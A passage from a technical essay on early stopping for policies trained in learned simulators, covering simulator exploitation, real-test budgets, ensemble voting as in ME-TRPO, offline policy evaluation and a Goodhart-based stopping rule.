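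The virtual reward, by contrast, was higher with the noise, averaging 0.362 per step over the last 1,000 updates, compared with 0.135 in the original run. The policy's KL divergence from the imitated play was also about twice as large. The paper interprets this as exploitation of the simulator. The evidence is a single training run, but the explanation is plausible because noisy images don't make an exploit less reliable once the simulated rollout has started.

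Noise can also help when added to the simulator's training inputs. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports that a moderate amount improved performance in some tasks. The noise is meant to teach the simulator to return to physically possible states after a small error. If this makes the best stopping epoch later, it does so by reducing model error, and the simulator need not be more random during policy training.

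#### More training in a less accurate simulator

*Model-based Policy Optimization with Unsupervised Model Adaptation* (2020) gives slightly more direct evidence on model error. It compares MBPO with AMPO, a version that also adapts the simulator to reduce the mismatch between simulated and real data. With more policy updates per real step, MBPO's performance fell a little, while AMPO's hardly changed. This is consistent with the idea that a better-matched simulator can support more training. But both methods keep collecting real data, and the experiment varied the amount of training between real steps, so it doesn't locate a best epoch over a whole run.

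A robot experiment may show the extreme case, where even the first round of training is too much. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced VLAW, a method that alternates between updating the simulator and improving the policy. On an object-rotation task, the policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% and then to 14%. The earliest policy was the best, as in the two-process model when $Gb \le Ca$. The paper also found that simulated rollouts could appear to make progress on a task without matching the robot's actions. Because the simulator changed along with the policy, the success rates don't isolate the effect of training for too long.

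### Why the 2018 table can't settle the question

At a temperature of 1.30, the Take Cover controller scored 753 in the real game, compared with 1,092 at 1.15. The controller trained at 1.30 may have still been improving when training stopped, in which case it needed more training, or it may have passed its peak and needed less. Its score may also have been close to the best that training at that temperature can produce.

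When training stops too early, the low score that results can be mistaken for the effect of a bad temperature setting. Adeel Mufti's *World Models Implementation In Chainer* reproduced Take Cover at a temperature of 1.15 and got a score of 680 in the real environment, with a standard deviation of 411. Mufti had stopped training the controller early because he ran out of time. The reproduction also differed from the original in other ways, including extra noise in the starting frame, so stopping early may not explain the whole shortfall.

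The long run described in *world models experiments* doesn't help either, because it covers a single temperature.

### An experiment that could settle it

Take Cover is a convenient test because its real environment is a computer game, so real rollouts are cheap. The experiment needs a grid of temperatures and saved policies:

1. Train five simulators on the same recordings, each with different initial weights.
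2. In every simulator, train two policies at each of five temperatures: 0.75, 1.00, 1.15, 1.30 and 1.50. Run each for 2,000 generations with the same population size and number of rollouts.
3. Save the starting policy and then 12 more copies, at generations 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 800, 1,300 and 2,000. Save the centre of the CMA-ES distribution, because the generation's top candidate may simply have been lucky.
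4. Test every copy in the same 100 real games, with the same random seeds.
5. Average the ten real-score curves at each temperature and find the peak.

Every temperature uses the same five simulators, so a difference between temperatures can't come from one of them having had better simulators. To get an interval for the peak, the experimenter draws five simulators at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and includes the policies trained in each. Recalculating the peak for thousands of such draws shows how much it depends on the particular simulators. If the peak is at generation 2,000, the last one measured, it should be reported as "2,000 or later".

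At the speed Ha reports, each run would take 40 to 50 hours on a 64-core machine, or 2,000 to 2,500 hours for all 50. The 12 trained copies from each run would need 60,000 real rollouts, six times as many as the original recordings.

Even this experiment would locate the peak only roughly. Each point on an average curve would be the mean of 1,000 rollouts, with a standard error of about 18 steps, not counting differences between training runs. In the two-process model, the ordinary simulator's real score stays within 18 steps of its peak from about epoch 104 to epoch 195. The experiment could probably detect a shift in the peak from epoch 142 to 302, but not from 142 to 165.

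A second set of runs should vary the model error while keeping the temperature at 1.00, for example by training simulators on only 1,000 or 3,000 of the 10,000 recorded rollouts. Without these runs, it would be unclear whether a shift in the peak at high temperature came from the added randomness or the loss of accuracy.

A small trial is already feasible. cybertronai's complete program takes about 20 seconds on a laptop, so running 100 seeds at each of five noise levels would take about three hours, plus time for extra real tests. This would directly measure how the best stopping epoch changes with noise, though the result might not carry over to a larger game.

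### Reusing a stopping epoch

The three invented simulators show how costly it could be to choose a stopping epoch in one and use it in another. These are the real scores at each simulator's best epoch:

| Simulator | Stop at epoch 91 | Stop at epoch 142 | Stop at epoch 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 632 | 668 | 580 |
| More injected randomness | 582 | 703 | 790 |
| Less accurate | 390 | 358 | 205 |

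Stopping at epoch 302 is best for the more random simulator, but with the less accurate one it gives a score of 205 instead of 390. Using the less accurate simulator's best epoch, 91, for the more random one lowers the score by 208 points. The sizes of these losses are invented, but a similar loss is possible whenever a change to the simulator moves the peak. A stopping epoch tuned at one temperature, dropout rate or amount of training data should therefore be rechecked before it is used at another.

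Comparing temperatures after a fixed number of epochs can also pick the wrong one. The ordinary simulator appears better than the more random one if both runs stop at epoch 91, by 632 to 582, but worse if both stop at epoch 142, by 668 to 703. Each temperature therefore needs its own stopping point before the comparison.

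## Choosing when to stop with a limited number of real tests

An engineer who can afford some real rollouts, or *episodes*, can look for a run's best stopping epoch directly instead of reusing one from another simulator. For a Take Cover run of 2,000 generations, the procedure could go like this:

1. Save a copy of the policy every 100 generations, which gives 20 copies.
2. Test a few widely spaced copies in the real game, such as those from generations 200, 600, 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800, with the same number of episodes each.
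3. Test the copies on either side of the best one. If generation 600 scored highest, test 300, 400, 500, 700, 800 and 900.
4. Apply a patience rule. If the best copy is the latest one tested, train for longer and test later copies until, say, two in a row score lower than the best.
5. Choose a copy, then run it in fresh episodes and report only that score.

Patience matters because real scores are noisy. Suppose the policy is still improving by 30 steps from each saved copy to the next, and each copy is tested for 100 episodes. With Take Cover's spread of 556 steps, noise makes the next copy score lower than the current one 35% of the time. The next two copies both score lower than the current one only 14% of the time, so waiting for a second low score prevents many false stops.

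If several copies score about the same, the earliest is a sensible choice. In the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, stopping too early did less harm than stopping too late.

### How many episodes a comparison takes

The standard error of an average score is the spread between episodes divided by the square root of their number. With a spread of 556 steps, 100 episodes give a standard error of about 56 steps and ten give about 176. Comparing two copies adds the uncertainty of both. For a fall of $\delta$ steps to equal two standard errors, each copy needs

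$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

episodes, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, here assumed to be the same for every copy:

| Fall in real score | Episodes per copy | Episodes for 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 989 | 19,780 |
| 100 steps | 247 | 4,940 |
| 200 steps | 62 | 1,240 |
| 400 steps | 16 | 320 |

A collapse therefore takes few episodes to detect, while a gentle decline takes very many. Checking all 20 copies for a 100-step fall takes 4,940 episodes, about half the 10,000 used to build the simulator. Comparing episode counts understates the amount of testing, because a trained controller survives much longer than a random one. At 1,000 steps each, the 4,940 episodes come to about 4.9 million steps, more than twice the length of the original recordings.

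Even with 247 episodes per copy, a test would miss a true fall of 100 steps half the time, because the measured fall would be below two standard errors (100 steps). Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 500 episodes per copy.

Performance on other tasks can be much easier to measure. In the car-racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber's finished controller averaged 906 points with a standard deviation of 21. With eight episodes per copy, a 21-point fall between two copies of the controller would equal two standard errors. They tested the best racing controller over 1,024 real episodes every 25 generations. This added only 4% to the number of real episodes, because each generation of training already used 1,024. Training a policy in a learned simulator doesn't use real episodes, so the same tests would be a much larger addition in proportion.

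### Why the winning score is too high

Real tests inflate the winner's score by luck, just as selection inside the simulator does. If all 20 copies were equally good and each had 100 episodes, the highest average would be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

$$1.87 \times 55.6 \approx 104 \text{ steps}$$

With ten episodes per copy, the excess would be about 330 steps. The excess also depends on how much the copies really differ, so subtracting a fixed correction doesn't work. If one copy is far better than the rest, it scores highest even without luck, and its score is hardly inflated.

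Fresh episodes solve the problem, as they did for Kieto's game-playing policy, because chance variation in their scores didn't influence the choice. One hundred fresh Take Cover episodes would give a 95% interval of about 109 steps either side of the average. The engineer has to commit to the copy before running them. If the engineer switches to the runner-up after a disappointing result, the fresh episodes have become part of the selection, and the new choice needs another set.

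### Getting by with fewer episodes

Two copies can share random seeds, the starting numbers from which a game generates its random events. Both then face the same opening and, at least at first, the same monster behaviour. If a difficult seed lowers both scores, it has less effect on the difference between them. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the paired scores, the number of episodes per copy becomes

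$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

For a 100-step fall, a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of episodes needed to 124, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 49. The correlation in Take Cover could be low, because once two controllers move differently, the monsters aim at different places and the game may use its random numbers for different events. About 30 paired episodes would give a rough estimate of how many episodes the method saves. The final test needs new seeds, because the chosen copy may happen to suit the old ones.

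Trials can't share seeds when no program controls the randomness, as with a physical robot or human customers. An engineer can still put a robot's objects back in the same places, which matches the start of each episode but not the later small differences in friction or contact. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) consider many repeated trials from matched starts too expensive on real robots. Alternating between copies is cheaper. If every copy runs in both the morning and the afternoon, a change in lighting or a worn gripper is less likely to favour one of them.

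Choosing which copies to test can also save episodes. The coarse-to-fine search in the procedure tests 11 copies instead of 20. *Successive halving* tests every copy briefly, drops the worse half, and gives the rest more episodes. One version gives all 20 copies 30 episodes each, then brings the best ten up to 60, the best five up to 120, and the best two up to 240.

| Plan | Real episodes before the final test |
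|---|---|
| 247 episodes for each of 20 copies | 4,940 |
| Coarse-to-fine, 247 episodes for each of 11 copies | 2,717 |
| Shared seeds with a correlation of 0.5, all 20 copies | 2,480 |
| Successive halving | 1,440 |

Coarse-to-fine search relies on the real score having one broad peak. Kieto's policies collapsed within four to six updates, so widely spaced tests could have missed their best period. Successive halving tests every copy but can drop the best one early. If one copy is 100 steps better than the other 19, which are all equally good, it has about a 17% chance of falling in the bottom half after 30 episodes, and it can still be eliminated in a later round. Even under the full plan, at least one of the other 19 would outscore the best copy about 19% of the time.

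Engineers may also want to stop a comparison as soon as the answer looks clear. An ordinary statistical test is misleading when used this way, because each look at the data is another chance for a false alarm. Checking a 5% test at five evenly spaced points raises the false-alarm rate to about 14%. Sequential tests adjust their thresholds for repeated looks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for comparing two robot policies. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. *AnyRank* (2026) uses sequential testing to rank policies, which is closer to choosing among saved copies.

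*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to scores more detailed than success or failure, to reduce the number of trials. In Take Cover, a score that recorded only whether a controller survived past 750 steps would treat survival times of 760 and 2,100 steps as equal.

### What recent robotics papers do

Robot experiments rarely allow hundreds of trials per policy. Ibarz and colleagues report that some image-based skills took a few hundred trials to learn, or two to three hours including resets. At 300 trials every two and a half hours, the 4,940 trials needed to check 20 copies would take about 41 hours, far longer than learning the skill.

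Recent papers that train policies in learned simulators mostly use their real trials to test the finished policy. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot to fit a square onto a stick with 5 mm of clearance. Training continues until the policy converges, and the paper gives no rule for choosing among saved copies. In 30 real trials each, the starting policy succeeded 53% of the time and the policy trained in the simulator 70%. The difference is about 1.3 standard errors, so the improvement is plausible but uncertain.

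Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, also tested policies after training ended and do not describe choosing among copies. They used AutoEval, a shared facility where a second policy resets the scene after each attempt, and ran five sets of ten trials per task. Success at putting a toy eggplant in a sink rose from 4% to 72%, a change far too large to be due to chance in the trials. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) likewise compares policies before and after training with feedback from a learned simulator, and reports that average real success rose from 43.4% to 75.1% over four tasks.

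*WorldSample* (2026), which combines real-robot training with simulated experience, stops training when the policy converges or has used as much time as the methods it is compared with. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't show whether an earlier version of the policy was better.

Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, in *Simulation Distillation*, come closer to tracking real performance. Their robot plans with a learned model instead of training a policy inside it, and they plot real success as the model receives more data. For manipulation tasks, they refit the model every 20 real episodes and measure success over 20 trials. In these plots, several competing methods get worse during fine-tuning, which testing only the finished policy could not have shown.

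These budgets can reveal large changes but not the small differences between neighbouring copies. For success rates near 65%, the last column gives the fall that would equal two standard errors:

| Work | Real trials per policy and task | Fall equal to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues, manipulation | 20 | 30 percentage points |
| Zhu and colleagues | 30 | 25 percentage points |
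| Sharma and colleagues | 50 | 19 percentage points |

Detecting a ten-point fall in success rate, from 70% to 60%, would take 180 trials of each copy of the policy. If WMPO's best copy had come halfway through training and the final one were ten points worse, a second set of 30 trials would probably not have been enough to tell which to keep.

### Testing the policy or improving the simulator

Real episodes can also be used to retrain the simulator, which can lead to better copies of the policy, whereas testing only finds the best existing copy. Zhu and colleagues measured the benefit of more training data on four tasks in conventional simulation software, which stood in for reality. Their method reached an average success rate of 47.1% with 128 recorded episodes per task and 57.6% with 1,280.

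The additional 1,152 episodes could instead have been used to test nine saved copies of the policy 128 times each. Whether that would have gained more than 10.5 points depends on how far the final policy had fallen from its peak, which the paper doesn't report. If a few coarse tests show no fall, finer testing can gain little, and collecting new training data is probably a better use of the episodes. If they show a collapse, going back to an earlier copy improves the policy immediately without using more episodes.

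The same real episodes can often be used both to improve the simulator and to test the policy. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins each round by running the current policy on the real robot and labelling every attempt as a success or failure. It uses these recordings to improve the simulator, then trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated successes. The success rate in each new batch also measures how well the policy from the previous round works on the real robot. In the attempted reproduction of VLAW, success fell with every round, so this check would have supported keeping the original policy.

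Test episodes from bad copies of the policy are particularly useful for retraining the simulator because they add examples of failure. Guo and colleagues found that simulators trained mostly on successful demonstrations predicted success too often because their training data contained few failures. Sharma and colleagues saved about 100 real attempts per task during testing and used them to update their simulator. After more training in the updated simulator, the policy's success rate at closing a drawer reached 95%. A policy trained this way needs new tests because the old scores are for earlier policies and the best stopping epoch may have changed.

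### When a bad policy is dangerous to test

Finding a peak means testing policies on both sides of it, including some that may fail badly. Failure is harmless in a video game, but a robot can break itself or hurt someone. Sharma and colleagues first run the finished policy in the learned simulator to check that it is safe to try on the robot. This screening can reject policies that look dangerous, but a policy that passes may still be unsafe. The audited walking robot's policies would have passed easily, yet the robot fell in every test outside the learned simulator.

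Testing the copies in training order is safer than starting with the last one, since each is likely to behave more like the copy before it than like the first. Engineers can also start at low speed, limit the robot's force, and drop a copy after a set number of serious failures. That copy's score will be imprecise, but good enough to reject it. An episode that an operator stops to prevent damage should count as a failure, because leaving it out would make the most dangerous copies look better than they are.

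When dangerous failures are likely, the engineer may have to stop the search at the first clear decline instead of continuing through a patience period. This reduces the number of dangerous tests but raises the chance of missing a later, higher peak.

### Failures that an average can miss

The copy with the best average score can still be a poor choice, because a small number of tests can miss rare but serious accidents. If a policy causes an accident once in 200 episodes on average, there is a 61% chance that 100 test episodes will include none. After 100 episodes without an accident, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 30 it could be nearly 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, you would need about 3,000 episodes without an accident.

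An average over different starting positions can also hide a policy that has stopped working from some of them. Sun and colleagues studied this in robot policies that learn by imitation, using simulated tasks. If $q(c)$ is the chance of success from starting condition $c$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, averaged over the starting conditions, is

$$P_k = \mathbb{E}_c\left[1-(1-q(c))^k\right]$$

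$P_1$ is ordinary average success. In the experiments, $P_k$ for large $k$ peaked earlier in training than $P_1$. Later copies of the policy became more reliable from easy starts while losing the ability to succeed from hard ones.

Suppose an early copy succeeds half the time from every start, while a later copy succeeds 95% of the time from 60% of the starts and never from the others. The later copy has the higher average success rate, 57% compared with 50%. But with five attempts per start, the early copy succeeds at least once from 97% of starts and the later one from only 60%. Spending 100 episodes as five attempts from each of 20 starts would show this difference, although 20 starts are too few to reveal a rare difficult one.

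An engineer who chooses a stopping epoch by testing only one task can miss declines on others. When Sharma and colleagues trained a policy specifically for one drawer, its success at closing that drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but its performance on other tasks generally fell.

Starting real trials from deliberately difficult positions makes some rare failures easier to find. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the simulator predicted the robot's movements correctly until the last frame but didn't predict that the square would get stuck on the stick. Starting trials with the square slightly misaligned would test that situation far more often than ordinary episodes do. The engineer should report the results of these trials separately, because their success rate doesn't estimate how often the policy will succeed in normal use.

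## Choosing when to stop without real tests

Some policies get no real trials before they go into use, because a failed trial would be too dangerous or the real system isn't available yet. The engineer then has to decide when to stop training using only the recordings and the simulator.

The simplest rule is to stop when the virtual score levels off, but that can be long after the real score has peaked. In the two-process model, the ordinary simulator's real score peaks at 668 at epoch 142. Suppose the program checks the virtual score every 50 epochs and stops training once the score has grown by less than 1% since the last check. Training then ends at epoch 550, with a virtual score of 1,124 and a real score of 452. A 10% threshold would end it at epoch 200, with a real score of 647, but the virtual curve doesn't show that 10% is the better choice. Wellmer and Kwok choose a controller by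 virtual score, which can have the same weakness.

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) describes the plateau rule as part of the standard approach, in which each round of policy training ends when the virtual score stops improving. In the paper's single-simulator experiment on Swimmer, a task with a simulated swimming robot, the virtual score was rising by the end of each round while the real score was falling.

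Kurutach and colleagues found that testing a policy from new starting states in the same simulator, much as a supervised network is tested on new examples, helped only partly because the simulator makes consistent mistakes. New starts can expose a policy that has memorised its old ones, but if a maze simulator wrongly leaves a gap in one wall, the gap is there wherever the player starts.

### Stopping by a vote of simulators

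Kurutach and colleagues' method, ME-TRPO, uses a model ensemble both to train the policy and to decide when to stop. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment for 3,000 steps, or 6,000 for the humanoid robot, and add the results to the recordings.
2. Fit several simulators to the same recordings. They differ only in their initial weights and the order in which they process the examples.
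3. Train the policy on virtual rollouts. At every simulated step, pick one simulator at random to predict the next state.
4. After every five policy updates, score the policy in each simulator separately. Carry on if the score has improved in more than 70% of them.
5. If the policy keeps failing this check for 25 updates, end the round and go back to step 1.

The updates use trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much one update can change the policy's choice of actions. Each update uses 50,000 simulated steps.

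With $K$ simulators, and $J_k$ for the virtual score in simulator $k$, the check calculates

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[J_k(\pi_{\text{new}}) > J_k(\pi_{\text{old}})\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. With five simulators, four have to show an improvement, since three out of five is only 60%.

Here is an invented example with five simulators, A to E. Each row compares the policy with the last copy that passed the check:

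| Update | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Simulators showing improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 700 | 690 | 720 | 680 | 710 | 700 | – |
| 55 | 730 | 715 | 735 | 700 | 705 | 717 | 4 of 5: pass |
| 60 | 760 | 720 | 740 | 690 | 690 | 720 | 3 of 5: fail |
| 65 | 850 | 705 | 745 | 670 | 660 | 726 | 2 of 5: fail |
| 80 | 1,000 | 690 | 730 | 640 | 620 | 736 | 1 of 5: fail |

The average rises throughout because the policy has found an exploit in simulator A. A rule based on the average would continue training, but the vote has failed from update 60 onwards. If the checks at updates 70 and 75 also fail, the round ends at update 80. An engineer who wants a finished policy, and not just a way to collect more data, should go back to the copy from update 55.

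A useless update can pass a small ensemble's test by luck. If an update were equally likely to help or hurt in each simulator, independently of the others, at least four of five simulators would show an improvement 19% of the time. With 20 simulators, the chance that more than 70% would show an improvement is about 2%.

The vote ends a round of policy training, but ME-TRPO as a whole stops when the policy performs well enough in the real environment. Someone with one fixed set of recordings can use the vote, but doesn't get the correction that each new batch of real data provides.

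### Training on the ensemble and stopping by it

Kurutach and colleagues tested ME-TRPO on six simulated robots: a swimmer, a snake, a hopper, a half-cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Rollouts lasted 100 or 200 steps, much shorter than in Take Cover. ME-TRPO performed as well as methods that trained directly in the environment, using roughly a hundredth of the real data, but it needed considerable computing time. The ant task took about 110 hours on one graphics processor, and fitting the ensemble took up most of the running time.

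Results improved as the ensemble grew from one simulator to 5, 10 and 20, especially for the half-cheetah and the ant. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because the extra simulators were also used for training. The paper's appendix separates the two effects by changing one part of a five-simulator system at a time.

One set of tests kept the vote the same but varied how rollouts were produced. Picking a random simulator at each step was the most reliable method across tasks. Using the average or the median of the five predictions let the policy overfit, and the half-cheetah's performance fell in later rounds despite the vote. When one simulator was kept for a whole rollout, the policy could also overfit to one or more of them. The ME-TRPO policy can cope with a switch at every step because its inputs are joint angles, speeds and positions, which mean the same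 thing in every simulator. Wellmer and Kwok's controller instead took each network's hidden state as input.

In the other set, the policy always trained on the ensemble while the stopping rule changed. The vote worked well across tasks. Stopping after a fixed number of updates also worked well when the number suited the task. Someone had to choose the vote's 70% threshold, the interval between checks and the 25-update tolerance, although Kurutach and colleagues say one advantage of the vote is that it adds no settings to tune.

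These tests suggest that training the policy on the ensemble did more to prevent overfitting than using the ensemble's vote to decide when to stop. Stopping by the vote didn't make up for training on averaged predictions, and a policy trained on the ensemble could do well with a well-chosen fixed stopping point.

Stopping according to the real score was not the best rule. Kurutach and colleagues consider it too cautious because the policy explored too little, which left the next simulators with poorer data to learn from. This result applies to a loop that keeps collecting data, where a policy that is slightly worse today may produce more useful recordings. It does not justify preferring the vote to real tests when choosing a policy to keep.

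### Errors that all the simulators share

Simulators trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, and then they all approve of the exploit. To see when this matters, split simulator $k$'s gap into a part $C$ that all the simulators share and a part $D_k$ of its own. When the policy changes, its score in simulator $k$ changes by

$$\Delta J_k = \Delta J_{\text{real}} + \Delta C + \Delta D_k$$

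Suppose an update lowers the real score by 30 steps, and each simulator's own error changes its estimate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 steps. If the simulators share no error, each has only about a 0.1% chance of showing an improvement, so the vote correctly rejects the update. If they share an error that adds 50 steps, each shows an improvement about 98% of the time, and adding more simulators makes the vote more likely to accept the harmful update.

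Shared errors are most likely in situations that the recordings don't cover. In the audit of the walking robot, for example, the recordings contained no falls.

ME-TRPO has a second weakness, which is easier to correct. It uses the same simulators to generate training rollouts and to decide when to stop, so the policy can gradually learn to exploit most of them, perhaps through a different error in each. A *held-out simulator* generates no training rollouts and is used only to score the saved copies of the policy. If the policy trains in simulators 1 to 4, training favours changes that raise $D_1$ to $D_4$, regardless of their effect on $D_5$. A score that rises in the first four simulators but falls in the fifth is therefore a sign of overfitting.

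The held-out simulator has to differ enough from the others to be useful, and there are several ways to build one:

- Fit it to the same recordings from new initial weights. This wastes no data but leaves many errors in common.
- Fit it to separate recordings. Chance patterns in one set are then unlikely to recur in the other, but each simulator has less data and is less accurate.
- Use a different type of network. This may remove errors that come from the network's design, but the virtual scores may differ for reasons unrelated to the policy.

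A compromise is to divide the recordings into five parts and leave out a different part when training each simulator. Any two simulators still share three quarters of their training data. Even separate recordings miss the same situations if they come from the same policy, such as the random policy in Take Cover.

We don't yet know how much a held-out simulator improves the choice of epoch. Kurutach and colleagues tried evaluating the policy with a single simulator, but don't report keeping that simulator out of the training rollouts. The case for holding one out rests on the equation above and the analogy with a validation set.

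### Estimating the real score from recordings

*Offline policy evaluation* uses recordings of one policy to estimate the real score of another. In principle, it could score every saved copy of the policy without relying on new real rollouts or the simulator.

One method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded rollouts that the new policy would have been likely to produce. If $\pi_b$ is the policy that made the recordings, each return is multiplied by

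$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A rollout that is twice as likely under the new policy counts double. Its weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step. A Take Cover controller always makes the same move in the same situation, so a single different move in the recording makes the weight zero. Suppose the random policy had chosen among the three moves with equal probability at each step. Of the 10,000 recordings, only one or two would agree with the controller for the first eight steps, and almost certainly none would agree for the first twelve, so the recordings can't provide a useful estimate of whether the controller would survive for a thousand.

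*Fitted Q evaluation* doesn't need whole rollouts to match. It trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the new policy afterwards. For each recorded step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, training moves the prediction towards

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s'))$$

The method can combine pieces of different recordings, but it needs an accurate prediction for the action that the new policy would take in $s'$. If the recordings contain no similar action, that prediction is unreliable, and training uses it to update the network's other predictions.

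A learned simulator can also be used to evaluate policies, as in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021). But if the policy was trained in the same simulator, the estimate is just its virtual score. The paper defines *regret@k* as the difference in real score between the best policy available and the best of the $k$ policies with the highest estimates. For a set of saved copies of a policy, regret@1 is the real score lost by choosing the epoch with the highest estimate.

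#### Why choosing can be as hard as estimating

An engineer choosing when to stop only needs to rank the saved copies of the policy. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, ranking them is no easier than estimating their scores.

The proof shows how a method for choosing between policies can be used to estimate a policy's score. It adds a first move to the task, which offers either a fixed payment or the chance to play. One policy takes the payment and the other plays. The method's choice between them shows whether playing is worth more or less than the payment. Repeating the comparison with different payments narrows down the score of the policy that plays.

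Known limits on evaluation therefore apply to selection too. If a task has $A$ actions and lasts $H$ steps, and the chosen policy may fall short of the best by at most $\varepsilon$, the number of recorded episodes needed in the worst case grows at least roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{A^{H-1}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

With three actions, each extra step triples the amount of recorded data needed in the worst case. Many tasks are much easier. For example, if all the copies have the same real score, any choice is correct. Fitted Q evaluation also avoids the exponential growth if the recordings cover what every copy does and the network can represent the returns.

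Liu and colleagues' experiments show that coverage matters. In pole-balancing and pendulum tasks, where about 1,000 episodes covered all the candidate policies well, fitted Q evaluation usually chose a policy close to the best. They then tried two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, with a million recorded steps for each. They used half the data to train the candidates, which differed in a regularisation setting and in the number of training updates, from 50,000 to a million. They used the other half to choose among them. Neither fitted Q evaluation nor their own method consistently did better than a random choice.

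That is close to choosing a stopping epoch, since many of the candidates differed in how long they had trained, although they had learned directly from the recordings rather than in a simulator. Liu and colleagues' own method selects the candidate whose predicted returns are most consistent with the recorded rewards. In one set of Breakout policies, it tended to choose the least trained ones, whose predicted returns were small, as were the errors in those predictions.

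*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports more encouraging results. Its many experiments included long tasks and policies that learned from camera images. With the right training algorithm and method of estimating returns, the estimates ranked policies reliably and led to choices close to the best available. Those conditions matter here because a policy trained in a simulator can move outside the recorded data, so the estimates are likely to be worst for the late epochs, when the engineer most needs to know whether the real score has fallen.

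### Choosing the simulator is a separate problem

Some offline methods choose among saved versions of the simulator. These methods are easy to mistake for early stopping of the policy because they also involve saved copies and training epochs.

The usual method is to keep the simulator with the lowest validation loss. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this does not always give the best control. They used a planner, which searches for good actions in the simulator at every step, instead of a policy trained beforehand. They compared prediction accuracy with real reward for 1,000 simulators of a pole-balancing task and 2,400 of a running half-cheetah. When they measured accuracy on recordings of expert control, more accurate simulators tended to lead to more reward. When they measured it on data from the whole range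 of possible states, they found no clear trend.

They also tracked the pole-balancing simulators during training. For those that predict a probability distribution, the reward peaked and then fell, while the validation loss was still improving slowly after 500 epochs.

In a more deliberate test, Lambert and colleagues used CMA-ES to adjust the last layer of one simulator, about 1% of its weights, to make the planner do badly. They applied a large penalty if predictions on held-out data got worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the held-out predictions improved slightly. Ordinary training doesn't search for harmful changes, so the test shows that a planner can do badly with a simulator that has a good validation loss, but not how often this happens.

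*Predicting Closed-Loop Performance of Latent World Models* (Smolyanskiy, July 2026) reports a possible solution, tested on LunarLander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two flags. Smolyanskiy compared 40 metrics that need no new real episodes to see which best predicted how well a planner would do with each saved version of a simulator. The best was the *reward observability fraction*, which measures how much the simulator's reward prediction depends on the parts of its hidden state that later observations can reveal.

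The result did not hold up in further testing. In a revised version of the study, *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) explain that the original claim rested on one training run, where the metric's correlation with the planner's real score was −0.71. Over more runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79.

They then screened 27 metrics, including the KL divergence that Khassanov proposed as an early warning. They summarised each metric in four ways and compared the resulting 108 candidates across 17 simulator training runs. With so many candidates, a high correlation is likely to appear by chance, so they shuffled the results between runs to see how high the best correlation would be by chance alone. None of the 108 passed this test. The strongest candidate had an absolute correlation of 0.82, but on 12 new runs its correlations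 with the two measures of performance were only −0.17 and −0.09.

Smolyanskiy and Shock found that in five of eight runs with identical code, the planner's real score collapsed as the simulator trained for longer. Validation loss kept improving even as the score collapsed, and in one comparison the simulator with the worst validation loss late in training gave by far the best landings. They recommend a small number of real tests. Their evidence comes mainly from one game, and they used a planner to judge the simulators, so another task or a trained policy might give a different ranking.

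Even a perfect choice of simulator wouldn't determine when to stop training the policy. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained one policy in each of nine saved versions of the same simulator, for 1,000 epochs each. They tested 20 copies of every policy, saved at different epochs, in 100 real episodes. The copy with the highest average score came from epoch 300 for some simulator versions and as late as epoch 1,000 for others. In seven of the nine cases, the copy whose worst episode scored highest came from an earlier epoch than the copy with the highest average. Because they trained only one policy per version, part of this spread must be luck, but the results don't support using one fixed epoch for every version.

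### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule that is guaranteed to stop training before the real score falls, without measuring that score. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In the paper's setting, the policy trains on a proxy reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but the environment's transitions are correct.

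The rule depends on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. With later visits discounted, these frequencies make up a list of numbers, the *occupancy measure* $\eta^\pi$. The policy's score is the sum of each frequency times its reward:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Training moves the occupancy measure through space, and a reward function is a direction in that space. The closer the directions of the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward, the more similarly they rank policies. The engineer has to supply an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the two. Training stops at policy $\pi_i$ if the next step would satisfy

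$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert$$

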